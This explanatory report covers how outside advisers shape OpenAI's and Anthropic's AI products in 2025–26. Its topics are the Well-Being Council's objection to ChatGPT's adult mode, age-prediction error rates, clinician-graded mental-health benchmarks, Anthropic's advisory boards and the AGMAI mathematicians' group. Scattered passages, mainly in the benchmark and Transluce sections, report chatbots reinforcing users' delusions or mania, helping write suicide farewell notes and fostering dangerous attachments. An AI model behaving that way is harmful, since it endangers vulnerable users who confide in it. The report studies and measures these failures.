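In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and be clear about what to expect. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) names the American Psychological Association as a reviewer of an early draft.

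OpenAI gave the council a smaller role. Some members, together with the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, had reviewed a family guide to using AI and a set of tips for parents. OpenAI did not say whether members were also among the unnamed outside experts who saw the principles in advance. The guide and tips can help parents who read them, but the principles matter more because they are meant to govern ChatGPT's answers to every user it treats as a teenager.

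The council's best-documented work of 2026 concerns Trusted Contact, which extends parental alerts to adults. In February, OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working "closely" with council experts and its physician network on the feature. It reported in the same post that a court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI had also cited its Nonprofit Commission while defending itself to California's attorney general, and a company can cite an advisory council in its defense in the same way whether or not it takes the council's advice.

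The feature began to reach users in May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. Trained reviewers then look at the case, within an hour if they can. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, with a link to advice on how to talk about it. The message contains nothing from the conversation.

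OpenAI said that the council had informed this work but did not identify any choice that came from its members. It quoted De Choudhury, as a council member, calling the feature "a step forward to human empowerment", but the quotation does not describe what the council advised. OpenAI had already listed connections to trusted contacts among its four priorities in late August 2025, before the council formally existed, when it was consulting some of the future members informally. They could have suggested the idea then, or worked later on details such as the warning to the user and the limits on what the contact learns.

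OpenAI's next large project on teenagers is a partnership with the American Psychological Association, announced in August 2026. The two will write guidance for parents and clinicians, bring together teenagers and families to hear how they use AI, and work on how ChatGPT should support young people in distress. Much of this falls within the council's remit, but OpenAI did not mention the council in the announcement. The association can also publish its own position on AI companies' responsibilities to children, which the council is not known to have done.

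## The Well-Being Council's objection to erotic conversation in ChatGPT

The members of the Well-Being Council are known to have opposed OpenAI outright only once. In January 2026 they unanimously objected to adult mode, but OpenAI carried on with it, the Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely in late March and does not appear to have launched it by early December 2026. The evidence that the council's objection led to the hold is weaker than the evidence for other causes, mainly doubts among investors and staff and technical problems.

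### The announcement

OpenAI was considering erotica before the council existed. In May 2024 it published draft rules for its models, in which it said it was "exploring" whether to allow sexual content in age-appropriate contexts. Joanne Jang, who helped write the rules, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that people should have "maximum control" as long as they did not break the law or violate other people's rights. She added that OpenAI was not trying to create AI pornography at that point. In February 2025 the company loosened the rules to permit written erotica in some contexts, according to Fortune (2025).

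On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon have more personality and accept requests it used to refuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). His reason, quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, was that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax most of its restrictions. He promised "erotica for verified adults" starting in December. He also promised a ChatGPT that behaved more like GPT-4o, an earlier model whose manner many users had liked, so OpenAI was planning to make the chatbot warmer and allow erotica at about the same time.

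OpenAI had introduced the Well-Being Council hours earlier. According to The Decoder's summary of a later Journal report, Altman had not warned his employees, and the timing added to their frustration. Nobody has disclosed whether erotica came up at the council's first meeting the week before.

The investor Mark Cuban replied to Altman that the plan would "backfire". He argued that no parent would trust the age check and that families would move their children to other chatbots, Fortune (2025) reported. The council's members made a similar point about minors three months later, so OpenAI had heard the concern in public well before it briefed the council.

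### The case for treating adults as adults

Altman answered his critics the next day, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing erotica to R-rated films, which society restricts to adults, according to Fortune (2025). He also argued that people would need more freedom to use AI as it became more important in their lives. OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently from other users, Fortune (2025) reported.

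There is a good case for this. Erotic fiction is legal and popular, and a company that refuses to help an adult write it imposes its own taste on someone who has harmed nobody. OpenAI also planned to limit the feature to text, with no erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the result would be "smut rather than pornography", much like a romance novel. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, the company was also training its models to discourage users from depending on them exclusively, and planned to study the long-term effects.

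Unlike a film or novel, a chatbot can reply to users, remember what they confided last week, and adapt to what keeps them coming back. Whether this makes erotica from a chatbot more harmful is a psychological question, and a principle about adult freedom cannot settle it.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest. According to the Journal, Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue. This gave the company a reason to take an optimistic view of the risks, though it does not mean that Altman's principle was insincere.

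### The January briefing

Nearly everything known about the January meeting comes from the Journal's March 2026 article. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had already told the members that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

Their first argument was that erotic conversation could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The reasoning seems to be that people in a crisis take a partner's words more seriously than a stranger's. If ChatGPT's safeguards failed during a crisis, its reply could do more damage to someone who had come to think of it as a lover.

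This argument applies to adults as much as teenagers, so a perfect age check would not answer it. The evidence for it is weak, because the deaths suggest that an intense bond with a chatbot can be dangerous for some people, but not that erotica would make such bonds more common or more intense. OpenAI later said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the effects of erotic chats. Altman's principle implies that adults should be free to choose until someone demonstrates harm, whereas the members apparently wanted the company to hold back while the harm was uncertain.

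The second argument was that minors would find ways to reach the feature. Even if OpenAI's software made no mistakes, a 15-year-old could use a parent's account or ask an older brother to take the selfie that proves the user's age.

Some retellings describe the objection as a vote. The Decoder's opening summary says the council voted unanimously against adult mode, but the article itself says only that the members "unanimously pushed back" at the briefing. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also describes the members as unanimous in warning the company and mentions no vote. OpenAI has never said that the council votes on anything. "Unanimous objection" is therefore the safer description, though it doesn't establish how many of the eight members attended.

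A vote, though not binding on OpenAI, would have required someone to put a definite proposal to the members, and outsiders might then know what they opposed. They may have been against adult mode in any form, or only against launching it before the age check improved. Those positions call for different responses from the company. Still, the unanimity is striking because members had disagreed in public about whether a bond with a chatbot could help a lonely person.

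### How many minors could have got through

OpenAI began introducing age prediction across ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, the same month as the briefing. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is used, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the model estimates that the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts several kinds of content, including sexual and romantic role play. Adults mistaken for teenagers can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification service.

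The Journal reported that at one point this system had mistaken minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives the largest number of minors whom the system would have treated as adults:

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

The figure of 12 million assumes that the 12 percent rate applies to all 100 million. It may not, because teenagers who give their real age when they sign up get the restrictions automatically. If half of the 100 million did so, and the 12 percent described only the rest, the number would fall to 6 million. Most of the same teenagers also return every week, so OpenAI would not be misclassifying 12 million new ones each week.

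Many of the teenagers misclassified as adults would never have looked for erotica. If one in ten had, 1.2 million would have been exposed to it. There might also have been a second barrier. Altman had promised erotica only to "verified" adults, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the app's code mentioned age verification for the feature. Requiring a selfie or an identity document from everyone who turned it on would have stopped most misclassified teenagers. But The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as relying on prediction instead of hard identity checks, and it is unclear which account is right.

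Other factors would raise the number of minors exposed. OpenAI presumably measured the error rate when teenagers had little reason to pass for adults, and some would have tried harder once erotica was available. More minors use ChatGPT over a year than in any single week, and each new account is another chance for the system to mistake a minor for an adult. The calculation also leaves out minors who borrow an adult's account.

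It also assumes that the restrictions work on the teenagers the system identifies correctly. OpenAI later launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens, which is not supposed to discuss sex, according to *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, August 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested it in October and found that its guardrails did not work as promised.

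OpenAI told the Journal that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but an error rate that is normal in the industry affects far more children at a company of OpenAI's size. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 users under 18 would let through 12,000. The rate also depends partly on how OpenAI treats doubtful accounts. Treating more of them as minors' accounts lets fewer teenagers through but makes more adults prove their age. The company says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure, but it has not published how sure it needs to be.

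Later reports gave slightly different figures. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, the Financial Times put the error rate above 10 percent, which on the same assumptions would still mean at least 10 million minors misclassified as adults. The Next Web took a rate of about 10 percent to mean that the system could misclassify one in ten *users*. That figure also includes adults mistaken for teenagers, who would have lost access to erotica.

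### Three postponements

OpenAI put off adult mode three times, and the council cannot have influenced all three decisions equally.

OpenAI first delayed the feature before the January briefing. On December 11, 2025, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that she now expected it in the first quarter of 2026. According to Peters (2025), in *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026*, she said OpenAI first wanted to get better at predicting age. Altman had also sent staff a "code red" memo that month telling them to focus on the core of ChatGPT through the first quarter, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout*.

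In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again without setting a new date. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more proactive. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also acknowledged internal concerns and technical challenges. Later that month, the Journal's article on the council reported that OpenAI still hoped to launch the feature in about a month.

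The third decision followed within weeks. On March 26 OpenAI said it had put the plans on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP story in The Star. The company had told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. In the same week, it announced that it was closing its video app, Sora.

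In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, noted that OpenAI still had no launch date for adult mode and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content. There has been no sign of a launch since. OpenAI does not appear to have given up the idea for good, since the hold is pending research and could end once that research is done.

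### What caused the delay

Investors seem the most likely to have influenced the last decision. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The Next Web thought this may have been the decisive objection. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, the Financial Times named investors' criticism and internal resistance as the decisive factors. The reports do not establish when the investors objected, but their complaint is consistent with what OpenAI did that week, when it dropped two consumer products and turned towards coding tools and other software for work.

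The technical faults alone could have prevented a launch. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and had to reverse part of that training. The Next Web reported that when engineers used data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. These faults explain a delay better than an indefinite hold, since a company that badly wants a product will usually keep working on it. They also make it less likely that OpenAI had a finished product in January and held it back because of what its advisers said.

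OpenAI staff also objected, though the effect of their objections is hard to judge. The Journal reported that employees had warned about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and users who neglected real relationships. Others asked how erotica served OpenAI's mission. One senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

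The case of Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy, is less clear. OpenAI fired her in January, soon after she raised concerns about adult mode, according to the Journal report that TechRadar cites. The company says her objections played no part in the firing. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the company accuses her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she calls "absolutely false". Whatever the reason for her dismissal, the dispute confirms that a senior employee was raising concerns at about the time of the council's briefing.

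In early March, OpenAI said it was postponing adult mode because it had more important products to work on. That is plausible, because adult mode would have needed engineers whom Altman's memo had told to work on the core of ChatGPT. The explanation was also convenient, because it let the company postpone the feature without conceding that anyone's objection was right.

Nobody has reported that the lawsuits caused any of the delays, but they would have made every other risk look worse. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and in the week of the hold it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors, according to The Next Web. If OpenAI had added erotica to a product already accused of encouraging fatal attachments, a plaintiff's lawyer would have had an easy case to make. A scandal at Elon Musk's xAI probably mattered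 too. Users of its chatbot, Grok, had created fake sexual images of real people, including children, and Engadget reported that this had made OpenAI's investors more worried.

The best evidence that the council influenced OpenAI is the similarity between the council's arguments and the company's final explanation. The members had warned about emotional dependence, and the company later promised research on emotional attachment. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times on "growing pushback" over unhealthy attachments and the exposure of minors, the same two worries the members had raised. But employees had also warned about attachment, and Cuban had warned about minors the day after Altman's announcement, so OpenAI could have arrived at the same explanation without a council.

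The timing also makes it less likely that the council's objection changed OpenAI's plans. The members objected in January, and in March OpenAI was still preparing to launch within about a month. If their arguments had persuaded the company, it would more likely have changed course soon after hearing them. Some coverage leaves the cause unclear. Outlook Business' summary says that OpenAI postponed the feature "after safety advisers warn" of the dangers, which gives the correct order of events but is easily read as saying that the warning caused the delay. The Next Web's headline lists advisers alongside staff and investors, although its article gives the most weight to investors.

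OpenAI would probably have shelved adult mode in March 2026 even without the council. The members may have helped employees who were already making the same case, which would be a real contribution, though outsiders could hardly detect it. No available account reports that an executive changed position because of the January briefing.

The objection became public about two months after the meeting, when the Journal reported it. OpenAI had not disclosed it, neither the council nor any member is known to have published it, and the Journal's source is not publicly known. The objection may have had more effect once it was public, because investors could then read that OpenAI's own experts had warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company shelved the feature before the end of the month. However, no investor is on record as having mentioned the article, and investors could have had the doubts about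 reputation and revenue described by the Financial Times' sources without reading it.

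## Economists, educators and clinicians who advise Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI was free to proceed with adult mode despite the Well-Being Council's objections. By contrast, members of the company's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, write and grade answers to difficult messages, and OpenAI uses this work to shape and test ChatGPT's behaviour. Anthropic's two smaller groups, one of economists and one of university leaders, are more like the Well-Being Council. Anthropic has credited both in published work, but neither is known to have changed a decision about Claude.

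### Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council

Anthropic announced its economic advisory council on April 28, 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications*. It asked members to advise on AI's effects on labour markets, economic growth and society. Their most concrete task was to suggest new research for the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work.

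*UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025) reported that Anthropic's council had ten members, including Tyler Cowen, faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre; John Horton of MIT's Sloan School of Management; Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania; and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Korinek described his role as guiding research and commenting on Anthropic's assessments of AI's economic impact. He took no pay, to stay independent as a researcher. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the other members were also unpaid.

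The clearest record of what members contributed is Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), which sets out nine kinds of policy that governments might adopt. It names four members of the council:

- Cowen supported faster permits for building, including in the energy sector.
- Marinescu suggested "AI insurance" for people who lose their jobs to AI, similar to the American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade.
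- Korinek and a colleague, Lee Lockwood, proposed studying taxes on AI services, robots and computing power.
- Horton pointed out the advantages of a value-added tax, which the United States does not have.

The tax Korinek and Lockwood suggest depends on how far AI has changed the economy. While people are still the main consumers, a government could tax the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) sold to them. If AI systems came to use a large part of the economy's resources themselves, a tax on human customers would miss much of that activity. The government might then do better to tax computing hardware, even though that would discourage some investment.

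Cowen's support was convenient for Anthropic, which was already campaigning for faster permits for data centres and power lines. But Anthropic also wrote that taxes on tokens, which would cost it money, "deserve serious study". That is some evidence that it did not choose its economists just to agree with it. However, it also wrote that the proposals were not necessarily its own positions, and all nine were for governments to carry out, so Anthropic could publish them without changing how it builds or sells Claude.

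Anthropic also funds outside economists through its Economic Futures Program, which it set up to support research and policy ideas on AI and work. In autumn 2025 it committed $10 million to expanding the programme. The council does not appear to have a formal role in choosing who gets the grants.

According to Anthropic, Korinek took leave from his university in 2026 to join its economic research team and lead a study of how AI could reshape economic activity. Nat Friedman at Meta and Sara Johansen at OpenAI had also gone from advising a company to working for it. Korinek will probably have more influence on Anthropic's research now that he directs some of it, but he has given up the independence he once declined a fee to protect.

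Anthropic does not seem to have announced a replacement for him or an end to the council. Ben Bernanke is now the economist with the most formal power over the company. He joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust in July 2026, which gives him a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. Quartz reported that he would focus on economic analysis at the trust.

### Anthropic's Higher Education Advisory Board

Anthropic (2025) announced this board on August 21, 2025, to guide how Claude serves teaching, learning and research at universities. Its chair is Rick Levin, who was president of Yale for two decades and then chief executive of Coursera, an online learning company. The other five members are:

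- David Leebron, former president of Rice University.
- James DeVaney, who leads academic innovation at the University of Michigan.
- Julie Schell, who runs academic technology at the University of Texas at Austin and is an expert in learning science.
- Matthew Rascoff, vice provost for digital education at Stanford University.
- Yolanda Watson Spiva, president of Complete College America, an alliance that works to get more students through college.

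Levin described the board's job as advising on "ethically sound policies and products" while protecting academic integrity and students' privacy. Its members know how a large university chooses technology and trains staff to use it, but none was appointed mainly as a classroom teacher or a student, so they have less to offer on problems such as marking essays that a chatbot may have written. Anthropic also hopes to win universities as customers. In that respect the board resembles the Public Sector Council, whose members had run agencies that were buying Claude.

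Anthropic released three free courses on the same day: one to help lecturers use AI in their teaching, one to help students use it responsibly, and one for staff who want to teach AI skills to others. Any institution may adapt them. Anthropic wrote that it developed them with the board and educators around the world.

The board probably contributed little to the courses. Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork developed them with Anthropic. Anthropic writes in the third course's material that the course grew out of a "long partnership" with the two professors and questions raised by an earlier course. The board may have reviewed drafts or suggested what universities needed, but Anthropic did not attribute anything in the courses to board members.

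The announcement still listed the same six people after July 2026. This is weak evidence that the board is still active, because companies often don't update old announcements and Anthropic does not appear to have said how often the board meets.

### How a clinician's judgement reaches ChatGPT

OpenAI's physicians and psychologists have practised in 60 countries between them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how it used their work to improve answers about mental health. The process has roughly six steps:

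1. OpenAI's staff define a problem, such as ChatGPT encouraging a user's delusion, and write a guide to what good and bad answers look like.
2. Outside mental health experts review the guide.
3. Clinicians write ideal answers to sample messages and analyse the answers that models give.
4. Clinicians grade answers from different models.
5. OpenAI trains the model to follow the guide more closely.
6. Automated tests check the model's answers before release, and OpenAI keeps measuring them afterwards.

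OpenAI breaks clinicians' opinions down into criteria that a computer can apply. It did this on a large scale for HealthBench, a test of medical answers that it published in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reported that 262 physicians helped build its 5,000 conversations, each with its own physician-written list of criteria. Each criterion carries points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

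Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has not slept for four nights, has discovered how to end poverty, and wants help moving his savings into the plan. A psychiatrist would suspect mania. In grading the chatbot's answer, she might give 5 points for not endorsing the plan, 3 for asking about sleep and 2 for suggesting that he call a doctor or relative, and subtract 6 for helping to move the money. An answer that meets only the first two criteria earns 8 of 10 points, or 80 percent. If it also explains how to make the transfer, its score falls to 20 percent.

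HealthBench has about 48,000 such criteria, far too many for doctors to check every time OpenAI changes a model, so an AI model, GPT-4.1, does the scoring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. OpenAI can therefore use criteria that a psychiatrist wrote in an afternoon to judge every later model.

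OpenAI does not seem to have explained exactly how it uses the clinicians' work in training. A lab can train a model to imitate ideal answers or reward it for answers that score well. With either method, if OpenAI tests a model on the same rules it was trained on, a high score shows that the model has learned the rules, but not that patients are better off.

OpenAI also consulted network members who specialize in forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm about a later feature that helps ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones. They advised on when the system should write a summary of a safety concern and how long ChatGPT should continue to consider that concern. The absence of such specialists from the Well-Being Council drew criticism.

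### The October 2025 results

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and published the results on October 27. More than 170 clinicians took part, though that number includes anyone who wrote answers, graded them or gave general advice. The psychiatrists and psychologists among them graded more than 1,800 answers to difficult messages and compared the new model with GPT-4o.

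OpenAI also ran automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The tests compared the new model with the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT had used since August 15, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | Answers graded | Automated score, August to October | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use |
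|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 507 | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. On emotional reliance, the share of answers that failed the automated test fell 94 percent, from 50 percent to 3 percent, while the clinicians counted 42 percent fewer undesired answers. The clinicians used GPT-4o as their baseline and the automated test used the August version of GPT-5, so both figures could be right if GPT-4o handled these conversations better. But the gap is a reason to trust the clinicians' figures over the automated ones.

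The clinicians' percentages are also relative. If GPT-4o gave 60 undesired answers out of 100, a fall of 39 percent would still leave about 37. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so failure rates on these tests would be much higher than in everyday use.

The last column is the closest to what users experienced, but also the hardest to measure. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Small detection errors can greatly change estimates of something this rare, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. Even so, 0.07 percent of a billion weekly users would be 700,000 people.

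Clinicians often disagreed about whether an answer was good. They reached the same conclusion 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this may sound reasonably high. But if each clinician called 80 percent of the answers desirable and picked them at random, they would agree even more often than the coin tossers:

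0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68 percent

The significance of the 71 to 77 percent figure therefore depends on how many answers the clinicians approved of. The automated score of 97 percent measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guide, so where clinicians disagree, it measures how well the model follows the view OpenAI chose.

OpenAI already tested new models on suicide and self-harm, and the work led it to add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases.

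### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI extended this approach to less urgent conversations in September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI argued that most earlier tests had focused on emergencies, although people also ask ChatGPT about difficult relationships, everyday stress and how to support someone they care about. A model that does well only in emergencies might give a crisis hotline number to someone complaining about a bad week.

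According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an AI-generated news brief in Chinese, the experts came from 22 countries and wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for 1,215 conversations in 19 languages. Each conversation has about four criteria on average, compared with nearly ten in HealthBench. The conversations range from everyday problems to emergencies, and the imagined users include teenagers, adults and caregivers.

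The conversations are synthetic, which protects users' privacy and lets OpenAI publish the test. But an invented user may state a problem more clearly than a real one, who might mention it only after an hour of talking about something else. *K-Bench* (2026), a test from outside OpenAI, partly addresses this by letting risks emerge over up to 20 turns. It also compares its synthetic patients with real conversations between people and AI. It found that current models can do "remarkably well" in high-risk conversations of this kind.

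### Grading answers and attending meetings

When OpenAI introduced the Well-Being Council, it wrote that the council would advise the company on its broader approach to well-being, while clinicians in the network would help shape the model's behaviour and test its answers.

A clinician who grades a model's answers has some advantages over an adviser in a meeting. If a council member warns that ChatGPT flatters people who may be manic, someone at OpenAI has to remember the warning, agree with it and turn it into an instruction. A clinician's grading criterion is already an instruction, and it can lower a model's score months later, even if the clinician has moved on to other work. Engineers trying to raise the score will notice the drop.

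Clinicians who grade replies for OpenAI answer only the questions the company asks. They can mark a reply in a romantic conversation as unsafe, but the grading form gives them no way to object to the product itself, whereas members of the Well-Being Council were able to oppose adult mode as a whole and did so. Good scores could even make a risky product easier to launch, because executives could cite them as evidence that clinicians had checked the answers.

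The graders are also harder to identify. OpenAI named all eight original members of its Well-Being Council, so a journalist could look up what each had said about chatbots. But it has described its clinician network mostly in numbers, with occasional profiles such as OpenAI Academy's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026), which features a paediatrician who helps lead it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the clinicians who found 39 percent fewer undesired answers were sceptics or enthusiasts.

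### Tests by outsiders

In all of this work, OpenAI chooses the clinicians, designs the tests and publishes the results. This conflict of interest is clearest with HealthBench Professional, a test based on tasks from clinicians' own work, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026 alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Optometry Times (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's account, the new product outperformed other companies' models and answers written by physicians. The result may well be true, but outsiders need to check it because OpenAI designed the test and sells the product that scored highest.

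Outsiders can do some of this checking because HealthBench is open. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used 610 of its mental health conversations to compare 20 models, with AI judges from three vendors. The leading models were statistically tied. Using several vendors' judges removes the worry that OpenAI's models are graded only by an OpenAI model, but the criteria still come from physicians OpenAI recruited. Anthropic and Meta also report HealthBench results, so those physicians' opinions now affect how competitors measure their own models.

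Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, designed its own test and published it in August 2026. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association, helped define 14 behaviours to look for. Transluce then simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from about eight developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, and it published a template of the agreements it had signed with them.

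The results support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it.

The improvement is harder to credit to OpenAI's clinicians because it seems to extend to companies that do not use them. Those companies may have consulted their own clinicians, or more capable models may be better at recognising a person in trouble. Lawsuits and publicity gave every developer a reason to work on the problem.

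Transluce also found weaknesses that a test of obvious emergencies could miss. Recent models would still help with a story about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes to relatives. Apart from banners pointing users to sources of help, the chatbot apps were generally no safer than the versions sold to software developers.

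## The mathematicians who set up their own group instead of an OpenAI board

In September 2026 OpenAI asked several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) takes no money from AI companies and publishes its advice. It issued its first recommendations on September 29, a week before OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model that the public could not use. As the group had recommended, OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model had attempted and later put money into an outside fund. But it refused the group's first request, to stop testing such models on advanced problems.

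### Results announced without proofs

OpenAI began training the model on August 28. By September 21 it had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million Millennium Prize problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. OpenAI wrote that the pace had surprised its mathematicians and that it was discussing how to inform the field.

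The company gave no details of most of these results. A doctoral student who had spent three years on a problem could not find out whether the model had already solved it, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the proofs or build on them.

Many mathematicians were already angry about how AI companies treated their subject. Nearly 8,000 had endorsed a protest statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) mentions what appears to be the same statement, a September 11 declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories argued that companies damage mathematics when they use famous open problems to test how capable their models are.

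The mathematicians were worried about more than wrong proofs. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard professor who joined AGMAI, told The Harvard Crimson that AI output often includes plagiarism, presents ideas unclearly and leaves out much of the scientific process, and that usually no human is willing to take responsibility for it. A mathematician stuck on a step in a colleague's proof can ask the colleague. If nobody understands an AI-generated proof, someone has to work it out from the beginning, often an academic whom the company does not pay.

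### From a company board to an independent group

Hairer traced the group's origin to OpenAI's response to the protest statement. OpenAI approached some of the future members about an external board, and Wood said they declined and organised independently. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes a friendlier process, in which those mathematicians decided on an independent group "in agreement with OpenAI" and then invited the others. The two accounts are compatible, as the mathematicians turned down a company board and OpenAI accepted the independent group, which it announced on its own website.

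Wood gave two reasons for the choice. She thought an independent group could serve mathematicians better, and the members wanted no "special relationship" with OpenAI, so that they could give the same advice to any company.

The group introduced itself on September 21 in AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on the blog of the mathematician Terence Tao. Its nine members are:

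- François Charles, of the École normale supérieure in Paris.
- Camillo De Lellis, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy.
- Timothy Gowers, of the Collège de France and Cambridge.
- Martin Hairer, of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London.
- Nikhil Srivastava, of Berkeley and its Simons Institute.
- Ulrike Tillmann, of Oxford and the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge.
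- Ravi Vakil, of Stanford.
- Edward Witten, of the Institute for Advanced Study.
- Melanie Matchett Wood, of Harvard.

The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre, hosts the group. According to Hairer, it also supports the group, so far mainly with computing, legal questions and communications. The members are unpaid. They offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, and have no decision-making power at any of them.

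These terms cover several points that OpenAI has left open about its Well-Being Council, such as whether members are paid and whether they may criticise the company. Hairer wrote that AGMAI's members had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public or whom they could consult, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". That exception suggests OpenAI shares unpublished information with them, though neither side appears to have described it.

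OpenAI still had a good deal of influence over the group's early work. AGMAI's first task was to advise the company on how to release its results, and only OpenAI knew what those results were or when it wanted to publish them. The mathematicians also became involved after the model had solved the problems, too late to advise on whether OpenAI should attempt them.

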